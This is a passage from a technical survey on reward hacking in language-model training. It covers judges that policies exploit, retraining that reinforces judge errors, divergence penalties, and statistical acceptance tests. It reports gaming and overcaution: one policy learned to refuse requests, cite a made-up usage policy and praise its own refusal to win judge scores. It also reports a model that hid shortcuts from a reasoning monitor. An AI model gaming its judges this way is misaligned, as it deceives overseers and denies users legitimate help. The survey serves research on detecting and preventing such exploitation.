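The runs used 256 answers per step. A pattern that makes up 2% of answers and passes 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.1 (256 × 0.02 × 0.61). Another that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so training should amplify the first pattern sooner even though the judge passes it less often.

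In the 36 main experiments, a pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest frequency in two. These patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began, and it began earlier when exposure was higher.

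How often the model's answers trigger each of the judge's flaws predicts which flaw training exploits first, but not always which it exploits in the end. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still spread. In three of four runs designed so that the more frequent pattern had the lower acceptance rate, a second pattern with a higher rate had replaced the first by step 300. Patching the first exploit may therefore leave another that the judge accepts even more often.

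Exploitation occurred on hard prompts, where the starting policy solved 17% of problems, but never on easy ones, where it solved 76%. GRPO's normalization explains much of this difference. In a group of eight answers, an accepted answer gets an advantage 4.6 times as large when it is the only one accepted as when six are accepted. A developer who tests a judge only on easy prompts could therefore miss the exploitation.

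Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning because the original policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if the judge accepted every one, earning 234 rewards at that rate would take about 8,400 steps, or 2 million answers. Their runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, but this result is weak evidence about a much longer run.

### When the outside judge is fooled too

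Exploitation can go undetected even when the policy is scored by a stronger judge that played no part in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model. It labelled data for training smaller Qwen3 judges, which then supplied the rewards for three policies.

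Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. After fine-tuning, the two kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test set. But training against the judges that scored immediately produced the pattern from 2022, in which the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. Exploitation was severe even with a 14-billion-parameter judge of this kind. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score rose to a very high level.

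Reading the answers showed that the Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse the request, cite a made-up usage policy, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The gold judge scored this highly, even though Liu and colleagues had added instructions to the judging prompt to guard against such tricks. GPT-4.1 also scored it highly as the judge of Arena-Hard-V2, where the Llama policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

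Improvement under a stronger outside judge is therefore not proof of a true gain. This also applies to other studies, such as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which uses the same gpt-oss-120b to evaluate policies trained with other judges. Keeping gpt-oss-120b out of training removes one source of bias, but not the flaws it shares with the training judges.

### Why retraining the judge can fail

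Developers often retrain the reward model between rounds, using fresh labels on the current policy's answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first by producing answers and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on those answers. This retraining changes the scores that the policy will get next.

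A policy update therefore affects the score by changing both the answers and the data that will shape the next judge. Standard training computes only the first effect and treats the judge as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the omitted effect the parameter-steering term.

A small example shows why the omission matters. Suppose an answer of y hundred words has a true value of y(4 − y), so 200 words is best and 400 words is worthless. The judge can only score an answer by multiplying y by a number w. If the current answers are all roughly θ hundred words long, retraining the judge with perfect labels sets w = 4 − θ. The table shows the pressure to lengthen the answers at each length.

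| Current length | True value | w after retraining | Standard gradient | Steering term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 3 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 200 words | 4 | 2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 300 words | 3 | 1 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| 400 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

After every retraining, the judge scores the current answers exactly right but still gives longer answers a higher score, so standard training goes past the best length and stops at 400 words. With the steering term, it would stop at 200. Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the judge's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces them.

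For a general judge, they show that a policy which accounted for retraining would maximise

r̂(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

I(x, y) is how the judge's parameters would change if the answer y had slightly more weight in the judge's training data. The vector g gives the effect of such a change on the policy's average score. Their product estimates how much labelling this answer will raise or lower the policy's future scores. The derivation assumes that the judge's training problem has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks.

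### Foresighted policy optimization

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the missing term back, multiplied by a chosen weight. They call this foresighted policy optimization (FPO). The exact term is too expensive for a large model, so they consider only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. If U is the true value and the judge minimises squared error, the correction becomes

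−(r̂ − U) × the squared length of the gradient of r̂.

It lowers the score of an overrated answer and raises that of an underrated one. This is safer in one respect than the exact term, which can favour an overrated answer if training on that answer would raise the judge's scores for the policy's other answers.

The correction needs U, which a developer doesn't have. A second version estimates the correction from the judge's last two checkpoints by subtracting the old score from the new one and multiplying by a chosen weight. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, FPO lowers it further. In the length example, the judge from the 200-word round scores a 300-word answer at 6 and the next judge scores it at 3, so the correction is −3 times the weight.

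The first test of FPO used a simulated task with ten dimensions and a known true value. Standard training approached the best point and then drifted away, while the version of FPO that is given U converged to it.

In the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B trained for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight answers and learned from the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied the "true" preferences, and Qwen3.5-9B judged the final models on 817 TruthfulQA questions. The version with access to the true preferences beat standard training 440 to 256, a win rate of 63.22% excluding ties. The version that used only the judge's checkpoints won 242 to 201, or 54.63%, with 374 ties.

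The larger gain is hard to interpret because that version used the true preferences to choose among answers and standard training did not. A fair control would give standard training the same information. The smaller gain is the relevant one for practice, but the evidence for it is weak, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.06 two-sided). Both results compare FPO with standard training, so they don't show whether standard training made the model worse than it was at the start.

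### When fresh labels do repair the judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) instead found that, in simulations with a gold reward model, overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the retrained judges came closer to the gold scores. The gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimisation. A restart keeps optimisation from accumulating over rounds, so each new judge scores a policy that has not already moved towards the old judge's errors.

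Which of the two outcomes occurs depends partly on whether the judge can represent the true objective. Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was particularly likely when the reward model had too little capacity, and that a larger one could make standard training work much better. Likewise, in the length example, if the judge can also add a constant to its score, retraining it on answers with some variety around 300 words gives it a slope of −2, and the policy turns back. In their language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the reward model, which limited what fresh labels could repair.

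The variety of the answers matters too. If every answer is exactly 300 words long, even the better judge's ratings cannot show whether longer answers would be worse.

Fresh labels also have to be correct. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, using gpt-oss-120b to label the fake refusals would have trained the smaller judge to score them highly. Retraining can repair a judge that learned the wrong pattern from good labels, but not a flaw in the labels themselves. A developer who relies on retraining should therefore report who or what labels the new answers, how much of the reward model changes, and whether each round keeps the older data.

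### Training that hid the shortcuts

Judges can also score a model's written reasoning, and training can exploit those scores. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Google looked for shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

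During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end, so the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who monitored only the wording would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

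In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the other run. The amount of training also seems to matter, since OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding a model for reasoning that passes a monitor can improve its behaviour when optimization is light.

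### Signs to watch during training

The following signs can reveal exploitation before it is obvious from the answers:

- The proxy score rises but a trusted score stops rising or falls. A growing gap is not enough by itself. If the judge's errors were independent noise with the same variance as the true rewards, the true score would rise only half as fast as the proxy score, and the policy would still be improving.
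- The score climbs within each round and drops when the judge is retrained. In the length example, moving from 200 to 300 words raises the old judge's score from 4 to 6, but the retrained judge gives the same answers a 3.
- Judges increasingly disagree about the same answers. Rescoring a sample with xVerify would have exposed the lone "{" at once. The disagreement is most useful when broken down by type of answer.
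- The answers become more alike. Developers can track the most common openings, formats and lengths, and read examples of any that spread quickly. Successful training also narrows the answers, so a person has to check whether the common pattern is a good one.
- More groups of answers receive identical rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tracks this share because such groups provide no learning signal. If the policy has not mastered the prompts, a sudden rise can mean that it has found an answer the judge always accepts.
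- The gain disappears under a different judge. This is strong evidence of exploitation if the second judge is at least as reliable as the first. A gain that survives is weaker evidence of real improvement, especially if both judges are language models, because the fake refusals passed that test.

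## Choosing a penalty that limits damage from a flawed judge

By the time training has visibly exploited a judge, the policy has already got worse. A penalty is meant to prevent this by lowering a policy's score as it moves towards answers the judge may get wrong.

No penalty can distinguish good changes from bad ones using the judge's scores alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for pass/fail rewards. Suppose a checker accepts two answers, one correct and one wrong. Swapping which one is correct would leave the training record unchanged, so any penalty computed from the policy and the checker would lead to the same update. An update that makes the wrong answer rarer in one case makes the correct answer rarer in the other. Any guarantee about the true objective therefore requires some outside fact about the judge's errors, and which fact depends on the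 penalty.

### The previous policy or a fixed reference

Trust-region methods limit how far each update moves the policy from the previous one. This keeps the surrogate objective accurate for that update, but many small updates can add up to a large change. In the earlier three-answer example, the judge scores the useless A at 0, the good B at 1 and the useless C at 2, and they start as 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the policy's answers. An update with a reweighting strength of 0.1 produces a policy whose KL divergence from the previous one is below 0.002. Sixty such updates reach a total strength of 6, where C makes up 80% of the answers and the KL divergence from the starting policy is about 5.5.

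A penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, limits how far training can move the policy in total. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is the reference reweighted by the judge's reward at strength 1/β, however long training runs. Resetting the reference removes this limit. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k runs with the reference reset to the latest policy after each run have the same optimum as one run with a penalty of weight β/k. In its experiments, however, resets gave a significantly higher true reward than a single run. The paper attributes this to the path that training takes, which the optimum alone does not reflect.

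Even with a strong KL penalty, the entire gain in pass rate could come from wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose a checker accepts half of the reference policy's answers. At β = 2.5, far above the 0.01 used in some of the earlier experiments, the best policy raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, at a KL divergence of 0.02. Moya and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to bound the share of accepted wrong answers, and their bound allows that share to rise by the full 10 percentage points.

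### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

If the judge sometimes makes enormous errors, a KL penalty may not even limit the proxy score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. It proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, its gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does.

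For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Answers with an error above 1,000 make up one in a million of the reference policy's answers, and their average error is 2,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 20 in proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.08. Answers with an error above a million make up one in a trillion. A policy that gives those 0.01% of the time gains about 200 at a KL divergence of 0.0017. This second policy gains ten times as much proxy reward at about a fiftieth of the KL divergence, and at least 99.99% of its answers are as good as before.

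Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. This can fail without independence. In their counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the judge makes normally distributed errors only on answers with a true reward between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of true reward, but the highest-scoring answers are mostly mediocre ones with large errors. As the required score rises, the average true reward of the answers that meet it approaches 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0) instead of growing without limit.

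The reward models tested looked light-tailed. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 answers by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. A search for adversarial text found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that gave this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.

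Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out unlimited proxy gains, but it doesn't make the judge safe. In the three-answer example, the scores never exceed 2, yet the true objective still falls back to its starting level. The judge errs only on a useless answer there, so its error and the true reward are not independent. Kwa and colleagues think a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

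### Why a chi-squared penalty gives a usable bound

The chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in rare answers much more heavily. For a reference policy π₀, it is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)², with y drawn from π₀.

The true gain is the proxy gain minus the change in the judge's average error e, so we need a limit on that change. Let ē be the average error under π₀. Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting ē from every error makes no difference:

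change in average error = Σ (π − π₀)(e − ē) = Σ [√π₀ (e − ē)] × [(π − π₀)/√π₀].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The squares of the first factor add up to the variance of e under π₀, and those of the second add up to χ². Therefore

true gain ≥ proxy gain − (standard deviation of e under π₀) × √χ².

In the three-answer example, the errors are 0, 0 and 2, and their standard deviation under the starting policy is 0.063. At the strength where the true objective peaks, the shares are 0.189, 0.623 and 0.189, and χ² is about 38.5. The proxy gain is 0.90 and the penalty is 0.39. This guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.51, and the actual gain is 0.52. The earlier bound, which multiplies the spread of e by the total variation, subtracts 1.42 from the proxy gain, so it guarantees no improvement.

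The right side of this inequality is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises it cannot be worse than the reference. In the example, the maximising policy gives B 94% of the time and C 6%. Its guaranteed gain is 0.74 and its actual gain is 0.84, which takes J to 0.94. With a KL penalty, J reaches only 0.62 even at the best β, because exponential reweighting favours C. The chi-squared penalty heavily penalises raising the probability of an answer that the reference gives only 0.1% of the time.

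This guarantee requires the standard deviation of e, including the contribution from rare answers. If a labelled sample contains no C, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the developer would use no penalty. A safer estimate has to allow for errors that the sample missed.

Chi-squared divergence also detects the heavy-tailed exploit. From the first policy in that example to the second, KL divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.0017, but chi-squared divergence rises from about 100 to 10,000. However, the bound requires errors with finite variance, and errors that exceed t with probability 1/t² have infinite variance.

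*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. For orders above 1, the paper proves a limit on how much the proxy reward can rise under a class of heavy-tailed distributions, but the theorem does not show that the true reward rises.

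They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with a small reward model whose scores they raised to powers of 6, 8 and 10, keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking but makes extreme scores far more influential. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the two scores more closely aligned. But the penalty weight was 1 at every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a higher order also penalised the same policy at least as heavily. A comparison with stronger KL penalties would help show whether the improvement came from the type of penalty or its strength.

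### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. With each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

The proof also uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but it replaces e with the part of the proxy that the true reward does not predict linearly. This bound therefore doesn't require the two rewards to be on the same scale, unlike the bound based on e. In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.98 and the guaranteed gain is again about 0.51 on the original scale.

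The theorem guarantees much less improvement when the correlation is weaker. At ρ = 0.5, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.27 × √χ², so guaranteeing an improvement of one standard deviation requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 14.

Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the bound can be at or below zero for every policy, even when some policy would improve both rewards. One cause is differences between prompts. A policy can use only the variation in scores within each prompt. For the bound to be positive, within-prompt variance must make up more than 1 − ρ² of the proxy's total variance, or 75% at ρ = 0.5. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, the judge had a correlation of 0.96 but misranked the answers to both prompts. Only 2% of the variance in its scores was within prompts, below the required 7.8%, so the bound rightly gives no guarantee of improvement.

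They compared penalties in five environments. For language models, the median true reward was 16.37 before training, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty's advantage of 0.13 over KL is small, since the KL results varied by 0.27 between runs. They also reported the best penalty weight for each method by true reward, which a developer could not do without trusted scores. Chi-squared penalties performed well over a wider range of weights than KL penalties, which may be more useful in practice.

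The choice between penalizing changes in actions and penalizing changes in how often states and actions occur mattered more in tasks with many steps. A small change in an insulin controller's actions can gradually push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the glucose simulator, a KL penalty on actions scored −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on state and action frequencies scored −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives one response, the two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent. For an agent that takes many actions, the theorem requires the divergence between state and action frequencies, which Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate with an additional network.

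Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst reward function with the assumed correlation. If G is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain is

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²).

For the three-answer policy this gives 0.52, equal to the actual gain. The policy that maximises the bound chooses B 98% of the time and C 2%, and its guaranteed and actual gains are both 0.88. The guaranteed and actual gains match exactly because, with three answers, only two reward functions have the required mean, variance and correlation.

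In their experiments, the method had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in all five environments. This is expected, because the method optimises worst-case return. They also report higher average returns and less variation over a wide range of correlations. The developer still has to choose ρ, and a value that is too high invalidates the guarantee. Both theorems exclude policies that give answers the reference policy never gives, because the correlation contains no information about those answers.

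### Pessimistic scores for preference data

Another approach subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each answer's estimated score. The resulting pessimistic score is a lower confidence bound. Comparisons can only determine differences in reward, so the bound should be on how much better an answer is than the reference policy's average answer. If these bounds hold for all answers and their average under a new policy is positive, that policy is better than the reference.

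In the three-answer example, if the scores for A and B are accurate, subtracting an allowance of more than 1 from the score of the rarely seen C would put C below B. Even unlimited optimization with no penalty for moving away from the reference would then reach J = 1.

The main difficulty is calculating the allowance for a language model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) review earlier methods that come with proofs. One, by Zhu and colleagues, optimises against the worst reward function in a confidence set, which is a collection of reward functions that fit the data well enough. Its guarantee requires a policy that is a simple function of known features. Other methods add a term to the DPO loss that encourages the policy to imitate reference answers. Huang and colleagues show that this can fail unless the set of available policies satisfies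 a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), which combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and R, any answer's probability can then grow by at most a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

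Huang and colleagues give an example in which data are missing. The reference policy gives a mediocre answer half the time, a good answer and a bad answer with probability 1/(2n) each, and other bad answers the rest of the time. With n comparisons, the data may contain neither of the rare answers, and the fitted reward may confuse the two. If this happens with n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the DPO policy gives the rare bad answer almost every time, while the χPO policy gives it about 0.2% of the time and otherwise gives the mediocre answer. DPO would also avoid this failure with a β of about 0.11, but the same paper constructs a harder case in which no value of β works for DPO.

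χPO's shortfall against any chosen policy π* is provably at most proportional to √((1 + χ²(π* ‖ π₀))/n), if β is tuned for that policy. Matching a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives 10% of the time therefore takes about ten times as many pairs as matching the reference itself. If the reference gives that answer only 0.1% of the time, it takes a thousand times as many. With π* = π₀, the bound allows χPO to be at most slightly worse than the reference. The bound's constant grows with e^(2R), which is about 7 at R = 1 and 22,000 at R = 5.

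The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward and that the available policies include the ideal one. It therefore covers errors from limited data but not bias in the labels. If the labels were biased, χPO would only learn that bias more reliably.

Later work applies pessimism at other points in training:

- *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give cautious scores. It reports that policies trained on these scores needed no KL penalty, while policies trained on the original reward model performed much worse without one.
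- *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that its penalty is equivalent to using the worst reward in a confidence set, assuming that rewards are linear in fixed features.
- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling and proves an improvement over the ordinary version. It describes the setting of the proof as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language.

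Foresighted policy optimization also lowers the scores of some overrated answers, but it uses changes in the judge after retraining instead of a confidence bound.

### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several reward models. Developers usually combine the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

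pessimistic score = −β log(average of e^(−rᵢ/β)).

Here rᵢ is the score from model i. The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks to zero, so a smaller β is more pessimistic. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose four of five models give C a score of 2, the fifth gives it 0, and all five give B a score of 1. At β = 1, C's pessimistic score is 1.18, so C beats B. At β = 0.25, C's score falls to 0.40 and B wins. The normal approximation gives unreasonable scores at small β, such as −2.4 for C at β = 0.1, although none of the models scored C below 0. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%.

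These scores are lower bounds on the true reward only if the models' disagreement reflects their errors. Models trained on the same labels, or from the same pretrained model, can make the same mistake. If all five give C a score of 2, the variance is zero and every rule returns 2. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their disagreement captures only 20% of the error variance on average, so the true standard deviation is more than twice the ensemble's estimate, no matter how many models are added.

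*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found this problem in practice. It used human preference data to test ensembles of models that differed in fine-tuning or in pretraining. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real exploits it examined. The paper also points out that confidence sets account for the limited number of preference pairs, but not for flaws in the representations a model acquired in pretraining. Different pretraining can help with those flaws, but it does not remove a bias in shared labels.

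### Comparing cost, assumptions and room for improvement

The last column shows the true objective in the three-answer example, where it starts at 0.10. The column's values assume that the developer knows the required quantities exactly.

| Method | Extra cost | What a guarantee about J needs | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the previous policy | very little | correct rewards | 0 after many rounds |
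| KL from a fixed reference | running the reference model | a limit on the spread of errors | 0.62 at the best β |
| Chi-squared from a fixed reference | the same, plus trusted labels | the standard deviation of errors | 0.94 |
| Worst case over correlated rewards | the same, plus trusted labels | the correlation with the true reward | 0.98 |
| Lower confidence bounds | an uncertainty estimate for each answer | bounds that hold for every answer | up to 1 |
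| Ensemble | training and running several reward models | disagreement that reflects the actual errors | up to 1, or 0 if they share the error |

The chi-squared methods do well here partly because the good answer is already fairly common. If the reference policy gave it one time in a million, a policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence of 13.8 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. Certifying a true gain of 1 would then require the errors to have a standard deviation below 0.001. Lower confidence bounds can allow such a change, but only with enough evidence about an answer that the reference policy almost never gives.

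## Testing each update against trusted labels

A penalty protects the true objective only if the developer already knows something about the judge's errors. The developer can instead use the judge to produce each update and then test the result against trusted labels, which are judgements the developer accepts as a measure of the true objective, such as those of qualified people. The new policy replaces the old one only if these labels show an improvement at a stated confidence. Kakade and Langford's algorithm also tests each candidate before updating, but it uses the same rewards for testing and training.

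### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) developed this kind of test for reinforcement learning. The developer chooses a minimum performance and a failure rate δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded data to find one candidate policy and the rest to calculate a lower bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use. The probability of returning a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

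This guarantee holds regardless of how the algorithm found the candidate. With a flawed judge, the algorithm may propose many bad updates and waste labels testing them, but each bad update passes with probability at most δ.

Thomas and colleagues calculated the bound without running the new policy, using a method from their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). The method reweights the old policy's results by products of probability ratios. These products vary too much for long language-model answers, so sampling new answers and labeling them is better.

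The 2015 experiments set δ to 5%. The algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on a simulated driving task, and never on a grid puzzle or an advertising task built from real data. On the grid puzzle, conservative policy iteration needed more data for a single change than the whole experiment collected.

The repeated version of the algorithm kept the minimum fixed at the initial policy's estimated performance. A later policy could therefore be worse than its predecessor and still pass the test. For monotone improvement, the developer has to compare each candidate with the current policy. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a later extension of the approach to other requirements, such as a limit on harm.

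### The test and its cost

For a language model, an acceptance test can follow these steps:

1. Train a candidate with the cheap judge, then freeze it. Fix the number of comparisons, the margin and the failure rate before collecting any labels.
2. Draw fresh prompts at random from the kind the model will receive. Use each prompt once, so that the comparisons are independent.
3. Have both policies answer each prompt. Show labellers the two answers in random order, without the judge's verdict or anything that identifies the policies. Count a win for the candidate as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0.
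4. Subtract the margin from the candidate's average. Accept the candidate if the result is above ½. Otherwise keep the old policy, and do not add more labels in the hope of a pass.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of comparisons. With n comparisons, the probability that the observed win rate exceeds the true one by h or more is at most e^(−2nh²). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = log(1/δ)/(2h²).

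At 95% confidence and a margin of 2 points, n is 3,745. The last column shows the number of comparisons each update needs for 95% confidence that none of ten updates passes wrongly.

| Margin | One update | Each of ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 265 |
| 5 points | 600 | 1,060 |
| 2 points | 3,745 | 6,623 |
| 1 point | 14,979 | 26,492 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trusted labels needed, so testing one large update takes far fewer labels than testing many small ones. A real improvement can also fail the test. With a 2-point margin, a candidate whose true win rate is 52% fails about half the time, and a candidate needs a true win rate of about 53.3% to pass 95% of the time.

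Hoeffding's inequality works for any scores between 0 and 1, which makes it conservative. Treating the average as normally distributed reduces the number of comparisons needed from 3,745 to about 1,691. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption like this one. If there are no ties, an exact binomial calculation avoids the assumption and needs nearly as few comparisons.

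### Testing many updates

If ten candidates are exactly as good as the current policy and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The 2015 paper gave the limit on this probability over k updates as 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected it to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. To keep the total at 5% over ten updates, each test must therefore run at 0.5%, which gives the figure of 6,623.

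The developer has to divide the total allowed error probability, δ, by the number of tests, including the failed ones. *SGM* (2025), which applies such tests to self-modifying programs, counts every attempt in this way. If ten accepted updates take 30 attempts, each attempt needs 7,997 comparisons at a 2-point margin. When the number of attempts is unknown, the developer can give each successive attempt a smaller share of δ, as *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes. For example, attempt k could receive δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, and the tenth attempt would need about 9,600 comparisons.

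*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a different kind of test, called TRUST, which lets the developer check the result after every label. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. In the simplest case, a win for the candidate multiplies the score by 1 + η and a loss multiplies it by 1 − η, where the developer sets η between 0 and 1 before seeing the outcome. If the candidate wins at most half its comparisons, the expected score never rises, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore accept the candidate with 95% confidence whenever the score reaches 20. At η = 0.2, a candidate with a true win rate of 60% takes about 150 comparisons on average to reach that score.

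Gao, Qi and Cui tested TRUST on agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. When the agents kept every change that raised the validation score, 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. With TRUST, 2.78% were not, and it had the highest average final gain of the methods they compared.

TRUST limits the expected *share* of accepted updates that are harmful, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of accepting any harmful update. If the limit is 10% and the agent accepts 20 updates, two of them could be harmful. In the theorem, losses smaller than a chosen tolerance also don't count as harmful. With a tolerance of 1 point, ten accepted updates could together lose almost 10 points.

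Reusing test questions creates another problem, because earlier results influence which candidates the developer tries next. A candidate can then do well on those questions by chance without being any better elsewhere. If all the candidates are fixed in advance, dividing δ by their number is enough, as in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), but this is not enough if they depend on earlier results. TRUST raises its threshold for reused questions, but its guarantee then holds only if the developer chooses a correct upper limit on the bias.

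When people evaluate a language model's answers, reusing prompts saves very little, because each candidate model produces new answers that need new labels anyway. Prompts usually cost much less than labels, so a developer may as well draw new ones for each candidate.

### Earlier policies and rare failures

A candidate should also be tested against a fixed earlier policy, because with cyclic preferences it can beat its predecessor and still lose to the earlier policy. This comparison also reveals small losses that have built up over many updates. If the candidate has to pass both tests, each can use the full δ, because a candidate that is worse than either opponent has at most probability δ of passing the test against that opponent.

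A win rate can also rise while performance on particular tasks gets worse. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit their own written instructions and keep any edit that raises the average score. In the worst of 20 settings, accepted edits made the agent fail 45.6% of the tasks it could previously solve.

SAGE compares the old and new instructions on the same tasks and counts only tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. Eight wins and no losses would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time if both versions were equally good, so the edit passes. An edit with five wins and three losses fails, because equally good versions would produce at least five wins out of eight 36% of the time. The developer can also give losses more weight and limit the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. Final scores averaged 8.73 points higher than under the usual rule. However,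 SAGE reuses its validation tasks, and Wang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the error rate over a whole run uncontrolled.

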